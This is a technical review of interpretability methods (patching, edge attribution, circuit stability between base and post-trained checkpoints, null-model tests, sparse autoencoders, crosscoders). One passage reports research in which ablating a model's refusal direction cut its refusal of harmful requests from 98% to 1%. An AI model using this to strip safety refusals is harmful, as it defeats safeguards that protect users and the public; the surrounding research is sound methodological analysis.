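Researchers can replace a component's activation along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Suppose an MLP's activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B, but the next matrix ignores it. The second can affect the output but is zero on both prompts. The activations are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. Now patch B along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. A's value along v is 1/√2 and B's is −1/√2, so the patch adds

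(1/√2 + 1/√2) · v = √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1),

and B's activation becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which it never was on either prompt, and the output changes. The ignored coordinate supplied the difference between the prompts, and the patch carried it into a coordinate that was dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a GPT-2 MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the John-and-Mary task. They searched for whichever direction had the desired effect on the output, so their search can favour such directions. The same could happen between checkpoints, with the base and post-trained activations in place of B and A.

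Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had worked on that search method, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first argument has some merit, because a useful direction in an MLP may well include a part that the next matrix ignores, and that alone doesn't make it an illusion.

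Two checks can help whichever side is right. One is to replace the whole activation. In the example, this changes B to (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, so patching along v created an effect that the full difference between the prompts doesn't have. The other is to remove the ignored part of the direction and patch along what remains. In the example, that leaves (0, 1). A and B have the same value along this direction, so the effect disappears.

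Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind a causal claim, including the assumption that patching doesn't activate a dormant route. None of the ten papers they audited had a section for these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the audit can't show how common the omission is.

### Backup components

Patching can also miss a component that the model uses. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher disables it, a later head that is normally inactive adds 2, so the logit falls by only 1. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that such backups make patching miss important components in large language models.

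Path patching can help detect this. If the researcher freezes the later heads, the backup can't respond, and disabling the first head lowers the logit by the full 3. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. In a test of what training changed, compensation may keep the new behaviour in place when the researcher restores a component's old activation, even if the change in that component normally produces the behaviour.

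### What transfers between base and post-trained models

Patching an activation from one checkpoint into another also works only if the receiving model can use it. If the checkpoints encode information differently, the patch may fail even though the activation contains what the behaviour requires. A successful transfer is therefore usually easier to interpret than a failed one.

Du and colleagues tested transfer in the Llama and Mistral families. They asked models to classify statements as true or false, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". To find where the model used the information, they patched states from the true statement into the run on the false one. They mapped the effects by layer and token position for each checkpoint. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base and instruction-tuned maps correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

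Those correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues divided the range of effects into 20 steps and set everything in the lower half to zero. Zeros that two maps share can inflate a correlation, as the black pixels did for saliency maps. Individual entries still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps suggest that the models use facts in broadly similar places, but not that those places match precisely.

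Next they patched hidden states between checkpoints. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. The asymmetry could also arise if the post-trained model represents the same facts on a different scale or in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

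A patch can also seem to succeed because the model already favors the answer the patch is meant to produce. On negated Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'bosque' does not mean 'forest'", a fine-tuned Mistral model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even when the statement was false, so almost any patch would appear to have made it answer "TRUE". Du and colleagues identify this case and treat it as uninformative. Patching in states from another false statement would reveal such a bias.

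They also tested whether a direction found in one checkpoint works in another. For truthfulness, they computed the direction by subtracting the average state on false statements from the average state on true ones. Adding or subtracting this direction could switch a model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The base Llama model's direction worked about as well in the post-trained models as their own directions did.

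Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They derived a refusal direction from each model by comparing its states on harmful and harmless requests in the same way. Removing the instruction-tuned Llama model's own direction reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, compared with 8% when the base model's direction was added. They conclude that post-training changed the refusal direction.

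But the base direction was not very effective in the base model either. That model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing the direction lowered the rate to 17%. The direction may have been a poor measure of refusal from the start, so its failure in the instruction-tuned model is weak evidence that training changed how refusal works. The direction also worked better in a version of Llama that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, where adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. A direction should work in the model it came from before its failure in another model counts as evidence about training.

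## Attribution scores and the comparison of circuits across checkpoints

Patching a model one connection at a time takes at least one run per connection, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Researchers comparing whole circuits across checkpoints therefore often estimate the effect of each patch from gradients. They keep the connections with the highest scores at each checkpoint and describe what changed.

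### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let z be a component's activation on the clean prompt and z′ its activation on the corrupted prompt. Let L be a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed. Patching replaces z with z′ and measures L(z′) − L(z). Over a small step, a function changes by roughly its slope times the size of the step, so

L(z′) − L(z) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇L(z).

Attribution patching uses the right-hand side, which is the activation difference times the gradient. The corrupted run gives every activation z′, and the clean run gives every activation z and every gradient.

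Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this estimate to an edge, the connection from a component u to a later component v. The input of v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so replacing only what u sends to v changes that input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ. The edge's score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) ranks all edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top k as the circuit.

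The estimate fails when the slope at the clean activation differs from the slope on the way to the corrupted one. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat (saturation). The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. If the loss is the KL divergence from the model's normal output, every edge gets a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum in the clean run and all its gradients there are zero.

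Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrow a remedy from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts' token vectors:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(blend k).

If the activation in the example changes linearly with the blend, the slope is 1 for a third of the way from 0 to 3. Averaging the slope over the whole range then gives −3 × 1/3 = −1, the correct answer. With the recommended m = 5, only one of the five points falls in that third, so the estimate is −3 × 1/5 = −0.6.

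EAP-IG can also do worse than EAP. For example, if the output is the product of two activations, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching either activation alone lowers the output by 1. EAP estimates this correctly because the slope at the clean point is 1. EAP-IG averages the slope as both activations fall together, so it underestimates the effect as about ½.

Hanna and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by corrupting every edge outside it and checking how much of the model's performance remained. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, so saturation was probably the bigger problem there. Circuits found by exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both. EAP's circuits were less faithful on several tasks even though they shared most of their components with circuits that researchers had traced by patching.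 A large overlap between the circuits of a base and a post-trained checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the checkpoints work the same way.

### The corrupted prompt as the reference point

Hanna and colleagues point out that EAP's formula is essentially gradient times input with a reference point. The corrupted prompt is the reference point, as a black image can be for a saliency map. If u produces the same output on both prompts, its edges score zero, however much the model relies on them. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters here, as it does for exact patching.

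Training can also change the reference, because each checkpoint responds to the corrupted prompt with its own activations. Suppose an edge in the base checkpoint has z = 5, z′ = 2 and a gradient of 1, for a score of −3. If training raises z′ to 4 and changes nothing else, the score becomes −1. The edge's measured importance falls by two thirds only because the model responds differently to the corrupted prompt. Reporting z, z′ and the gradient separately for such edges would show which of them changed.

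One advantage of edge scores over raw activations is that a compensated rotation of the residual stream doesn't change them. It rotates the activation difference and the gradient together, so their dot product stays the same.

### What the scores cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what scores from complete and linear attribution methods can reveal. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the reference. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features.

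Suppose someone wants to use these scores to decide whether a small increase in one feature raises or lowers the model's output. Call the test's sensitivity its chance of reporting "lowers" when that is true, and its specificity its chance of not reporting it when "raises" is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin does equally well. The theorem assumes that the reference lies at least partly outside the range of small changes, and that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do.

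A feature can have the same attribution score in two models that respond differently to it. Suppose x is the only feature, the reference is x = 0, and the input is x = 1. Model A outputs 2x. Model B's output rises from 0 at the reference to 3 at x = 0.5, then falls to 2 at x = 1. Increasing x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, but both outputs go from 0 to 2 between the reference and the input, so completeness gives x a score of 2 in both models.

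Real networks might not behave like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

The theorem still allows reliable conclusions in several cases. The gradient reliably detects sensitivity to small enough changes, and these methods all work on linear models. Evaluating the model repeatedly also works. For ten features and a model whose output changes smoothly enough, about 20,000 evaluations can detect a dependence with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

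Edge attribution patching (EAP) isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) generally isn't complete either, because a straight path between token vectors doesn't necessarily produce a straight path in the activations. Patching also measures the effect of moving all the way to the reference, rather than the effect of a small change. However, a high score doesn't show that amplifying a component further would strengthen the behaviour. Researchers can use the scores to shortlist edges, then patch the ones that matter to their claim in both checkpoints.

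### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the prompts and settings used to find them. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An edge's attribution score varies across prompts, partly because a model may use the edge more on some prompts than on others. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. But even small differences can change the circuit when researchers apply a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.100, an edge that scores 0.103 on one set of prompts and 0.098 on another is in one circuit and missing from the other.

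Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original dataset. They repeated the whole search on each sample, for three tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.561, which for two circuits of 1,000 edges each means about 719 shared edges. Instruction tuning made little difference to how stable the circuits were across samples.

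The average was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than for bootstrap samples (0.561). This is surprising, because a new dataset of the same size should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample. Something else about the datasets may have differed, so 0.561 is only a rough guide. All three averages are below 0.8, which the paper tentatively suggests as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

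The settings mattered even more in some cases. In the Greater-Than task, the model must complete text such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. Two configurations of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges for this task in the instruction-tuned Llama. The circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, but shared only three edges. Whether a single correct circuit exists is a separate question. For the John-and-Mary task, the Llama circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behavior well.

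Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, took six known circuits and tested each against three ideals:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full model.
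- **Minimality:** removing any edge does more damage than removing an irrelevant edge added at random for comparison.

Two of the circuits came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers. The circuit that continues repeated text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and the one that completes Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The circuits for the John-and-Mary and Greater-Than tasks failed all three.

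Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence, because the null hypothesis in both is that the ideal holds, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a violation. With enough data, the independence test could also fail a circuit over a trivial leak. Still, the circuits for John-and-Mary and Greater-Than were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

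Minimality matters most for comparing checkpoints. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the John-and-Mary circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. If half of a circuit's edges are unnecessary, many could enter or leave the circuit during training without any real change in how the model does the task.

### The noise floor

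Suppose training changed nothing, and a researcher estimates every edge's effect once in each checkpoint. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The difference between two estimates then has standard deviation √2 · s. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

E|difference| = √2 · s · √(2/π) = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s.

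Summed over 10,000 edges, the distance between the two identical checkpoints is about 11,300s, or 113 if s is 0.01. This total would also vary little, because the errors of so many edges average out. Its standard deviation is only about 0.85, so nearly every repetition would give a distance between 111 and 115. Getting the same distance with several random seeds is therefore no evidence that anything changed.

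The noise floor can also hide a real change. If 100 of the 10,000 edges truly changed by 10s each, the total would rise by only about 8%. Subtracting the floor doesn't fully solve this, because a true change of s in one edge raises its expected absolute difference only from 1.13s to 1.40s. Squared differences work better because their expected value for a true change of d is d² + 2s², so subtracting 2s² leaves d² on average.

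Using the same prompts for both checkpoints lowers the noise floor, because part of the error is common to both and cancels. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the floor halves. But measuring one checkpoint twice on the same prompts with a deterministic method always gives a distance of zero, so that distance can't be used to estimate the noise.

Comparing a checkpoint with itself is useful only if the two runs use different prompts, and different random seeds if the method uses a seed. A researcher could split the prompts into halves A and B and compare the base checkpoint on A with itself on B, the post-trained checkpoint on A with itself on B, and the base checkpoint on A with the post-trained checkpoint on B. The third distance is evidence of change only to the extent that it exceeds each of the first two.

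### Whether fine-tuning rewires circuits

The box-tracking study found that fine-tuning strengthened a circuit the base model already had. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such results may not apply to tasks the base model does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 rose from 18% to about 80%.

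Wang and colleagues ran EAP-IG at the start of fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints, using problems held out from training, and kept the top 5% of edges each time. They then counted how many edges and components entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, as a percentage of the number in the initial circuit. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. Edges also changed more than components in two larger models and under full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between components.

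The counting method tends to produce this result even if training changes nothing, because a component leaves the circuit only when it loses all its edges. If each component has ten edges in the circuit and noise independently removes each edge with 20% probability, about a fifth of the edges disappear, but the chance that a given component disappears is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. To show that training rewires connections, the study would need to report how often edges and components change between two measurements of the same checkpoint, which it does not.

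In a related test, Wang and colleagues altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, for example by changing 12 + 7 to 12 − 7, and measured how much the circuit's edges overlapped with the original ones. The overlap was higher in the base and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialized one. The test measures how much a circuit varies within a checkpoint, but the study does not compare that variation with the changes between checkpoints.

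Two other results suggest that noise does not explain all the changes. The number of changes fell as training went on, while constant noise would have kept it level. When the researchers gave more trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five random layers. However, the most-changed layers had a higher learning rate than ordinary LoRA used on these sums, so the comparison is fair only if the random layers had it too.

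### Whether circuits migrate

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that circuits move to new components during supervised fine-tuning, so a circuit found beforehand is a poor guide to which weights to train. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for ten epochs (passes through the data), drawing on 15 datasets. Most runs combined a target task with another on which the model was supposed to keep its performance. They found the main circuits with EdgePruning, which learns a mask over the edges and does not rely on EAP's gradient estimate.

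Circuit distance is the sum of the absolute changes in every edge's effect since the start of training, divided by the largest range of effects. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between edge effects estimated at the same checkpoint from two random subsets, each containing 20% of the data.

Circuits changed on every task, and attention components usually changed more than MLPs. Circuits changed even when the researchers used only examples that the base model already answered correctly. This comparison isn't a no-change control, because training still altered the weights and lowered accuracy on those examples by 3 to 7 points. The table shows the results for attention components in Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 10⁻⁵.

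| Target task | Circuit stability | Circuit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Resolving ambiguous references | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Grammatical agreement | 0.53 | 1.89 |
| Boolean logic | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.45 | 1.67 |

The three tasks with the least stable circuits have the three largest distances. Chen and colleagues interpret low stability as a sign that the model is still refining its mechanism. But low stability also means the edge estimates are noisy, and noise alone would increase the distance. The same problem affects the contrast between attention and MLPs, because attention circuits were less stable. The sum also probably includes many more attention edges, since each layer has many heads.

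In a run that trained Mistral-7B only to continue repeated text, the distance was 0 before training, 1.25 after one epoch, and between 1.33 and 1.65 from then on. The initial zero comes from comparing a circuit with itself, so it doesn't measure the noise floor. Accuracy was 0% after epoch 4 and 88% after epoch 10, yet the distances were 1.41 and 1.35. Two models can be equally far from the base model in different directions, but noise would also produce a sudden jump followed by a plateau. But stability rose from 0.63 to 0.89 by the end, so noise in the later circuits probably doesn't explain the whole distance.

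Chen and colleagues considered whether small samples caused the migration. On the John-and-Mary task, increasing the dataset from 500 to 100,000 examples only reduced the attention distance from 1.57 to 1.50. This would be good evidence against sampling noise if they also used the extra examples to estimate the circuits. But 200 times as many examples should have removed most of the sampling noise, and stability rose only from 0.55 to 0.70. Either the circuit estimates didn't use the extra examples, or much of the noise came from elsewhere, such as learning the mask.

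The study reports no same-checkpoint distance, and its stability scores can't replace one because a rank correlation is in different units. The missing number should be easy to get. The researchers already extract circuits from two subsets at each checkpoint, so they could compute the circuit distance between those. (Subsets of 20% would give a higher floor than the full dataset.)

In a test of whether the circuits were useful, training only the 800 components identified before fine-tuning worked no better than training 800 random ones. This could be because the circuit migrated during fine-tuning or because it was badly estimated. Training the components identified after an ordinary fine-tuning run worked better on arithmetic, which suggests that the later circuit contained some information about where training acts.

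A signed measure makes noise easier to rule out, because random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two 7-billion-parameter models with versions post-trained to fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. They computed the average layer of the components in the top 1,000 EAP-IG edges, weighted by attribution. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, this average moved from layer 16.5 to 4.8 in the Qwen pair. The bootstrap interval for the shift was −12.2 to −11.1, far from the zero expected without a change. Kong and colleagues attribute the shift to the whole adaptation, because the training objective, the data and the way the model makes predictions all changed together.

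The two models' Countdown circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.008, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.012. That interval measures uncertainty in the overlap between the models. It does not show how much two circuits from the same model would overlap if they were found using different samples of prompts. In the study by Méloux and colleagues, the overlap between resampled circuits from a single model averaged 0.561, so noise alone could explain an overlap of 0.5 but is very unlikely to explain one of 0.008.

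## Findings that also appear where no mechanism or change exists

Comparing a checkpoint with itself shows how large a difference a method measures when nothing has changed. The same idea applies to a null model, which is a comparison model that lacks the mechanism or change in question. If a method gives the same result on the null model, that result is not evidence for the mechanism or change.

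In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

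*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's token vectors at every layer. They then tested each of the main directions of variation for correlation with the sentence's sentiment, and some correlated at p < 0.05. With 12 layers and 50 directions per layer, for example, about 30 of the 600 tests would pass by chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove these findings, but it would not remove the further result that a probe trained on the same random network predicted sentiment better than chance.

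### Testing against random networks

The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to the real model and to B null models, and to compare how well the resulting explanations fit. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as strong as the real one) / (B + 1).

With B = 99 random networks, p is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01 if none of them matches the real model, 0.05 if four do, and 0.31 if 30 do. The added 1 counts the real result itself. If the real model were no different from the random networks, its result would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would land in the top five 5% of the time. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.05 with 19 random networks.

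Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing. Later layers showed an upward trend, but no layer was significantly better than the 100 random versions of BERT used as null models. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Probes can do well on a random network because it still gives each word its own vector, and words like "terrible" reveal a lot about a review. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

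A third experiment used Pythia-160M and probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in all the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the probes could still recover about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the last layer the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the null results. A claim that the layers learned geography should rest on that gap, because most of the probe's success comes from the embeddings.

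### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the seed, the data or the settings, or comes from many uncorrected tests. The circuits that changed from one sample of prompts to another had this problem.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A search for a single refusal direction will return one even if the model uses several.
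- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measure and claim:** the researcher measures something other than what the claim is about, for example by treating a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept.

Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests address estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch. None of these solves non-identifiability, which has two sources and is, according to the paper, the deepest of the four problems.

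Underspecification means that the data fit more than one explanation. It mainly affects predictive methods such as probes and feature dictionaries. For example, two probes can be equally accurate on film reviews when one detects praise and the other detects the names of good directors. Only new data would tell them apart. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help.

Overdetermination means that the model itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever component A or component B fires, and both fire on every harmful request. If either component is disabled, the other still reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't distinguish them. Comparing them with random networks doesn't either, because both would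 outscore all 99 null models and get p = 0.01.

A different intervention, forcing A on while the model reads a harmless request, makes the model refuse. This rules out the circuit that contains only B, which predicts no refusal. Forcing B on rules out the circuit that contains only A, so the correct explanation includes both. These interventions were easy to find because the example specifies where the two routes are. In a real network, finding an intervention that distinguishes the explanations is an open problem, and until someone does, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

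### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Feature dictionaries have had the most thorough testing against null models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a feature dictionary for a single model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active. It limits the active latents either by adding a penalty proportional to their strengths (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest strengths for each token (TopK). Researchers then label the latents by reading the text that activates them.

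In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. Some copies had Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, with or without the original embeddings. Others were the models' checkpoints from before training. As a further control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

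A language model scored each latent by describing what activated it, then using that description to judge whether marked tokens in new text had also activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest, the randomized versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version.

An SAE trained on a random network can yield features with sensible labels because the input may already have sparse structure. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of concepts, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions and z holds their strengths. A random weight matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse strengths. The SAE can therefore recover concepts that were already in the text and that the network did nothing to compute. Real layers also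 contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments random networks preserved this sparse structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

The trained and random models did differ in the entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires. A latent that fires only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of trained models but was generally lower in randomized ones, where latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, but only the trained models combined it with good descriptions.

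Defenders of SAEs mostly dispute how broadly the result applies. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accept the results but attribute them partly to the automatic labelling. Two earlier studies, one of one-layer transformers and one of chess models, had found clear differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues agree that SAEs may well capture learned features, but they claim that a high average score can't show this, and none of the replies contradicts that claim.

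### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized the dictionary instead. They trained three restricted versions of each SAE. One had fixed random decoder directions, one had a fixed random encoder, and a "soft-frozen" one had decoder directions that could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

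In the main comparison, the best handicapped SAE scored 0.87 for the quality of automatic labels, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change the country a model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

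These pairs don't all come from the same handicapped SAE. The table gives results for one type of SAE in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
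| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained significantly more variance than the handicapped versions in all 30 comparisons, which covered three model layers and two types of SAE. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the versions perform equally well.

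The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r, so it can move as far as 0.8r + 0.6t, where t is any direction at right angles to r. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any given feature, so a soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, compared with typically 0.02 for a purely random one. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cuts the reachable similarity to about 0.31, but it lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores do respond to learning, but too weakly to show that an SAE has found the model's features.

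Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, which rose to 99.9% when all features were equally common. On real activations, however, handicapped TopK SAEs came about as close to the trained version as the other types did. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports that criticism. Chanin rescored the same SAE with different seeds, among other tests, and concludes that researchers should stop using two of the standard benchmark's metrics.

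### How a crosscoder can make old features look new

Unlike an SAE, a crosscoder describes two models, with one set of strengths for both but two directions for each latent:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ · d_base,ⱼ and h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ · d_chat,ⱼ,

where h is a model's state and fⱼ is the strength of latent j. (Each sum also has a constant term.) If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Researchers therefore scored each latent by

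Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)),

which is 1 for a latent found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model and 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both. When they plotted Δ, the latents fell into three neat groups, and some researchers took the "chat-only" group to be concepts that chat training had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of that group came from the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is

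Σ fⱼ · (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖).

This penalty can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

**Complete shrinkage** happens when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose its strength is 1 in the chat model's state and 0.3 in the base model's, and f = 1 whenever the latent fires. For each model, training sets the length d to minimize (a − d)² + λd, where a is the concept's strength in that model and λ is the penalty weight. The solution is d = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat direction has length 0.7 and the base direction has length 0. The latent therefore has Δ = 1, although the concept is 30% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

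**Latent decoupling** happens when the base model also has the concept that a chat-only latent represents, but the crosscoder uses other latents to represent it there. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in both models. A single shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same text add 1 each, for the same total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that point in exactly the same direction.

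#### Latent scaling

To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues took each latent's contribution to the chat model and asked how much of it was present in the base model. They found the multiple β_base that minimizes

Σ ‖β · fⱼ(x) · d_chat,ⱼ − h_base(x)‖²

over many texts x, and the corresponding β_chat for the chat model's own states. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3.

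They then repeated the measurement on the part of the base model's state that the crosscoder had reconstructed and on the part it had missed. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the missed part because no base direction represents it, whereas after decoupling it is in the reconstructed part because other latents represent it.

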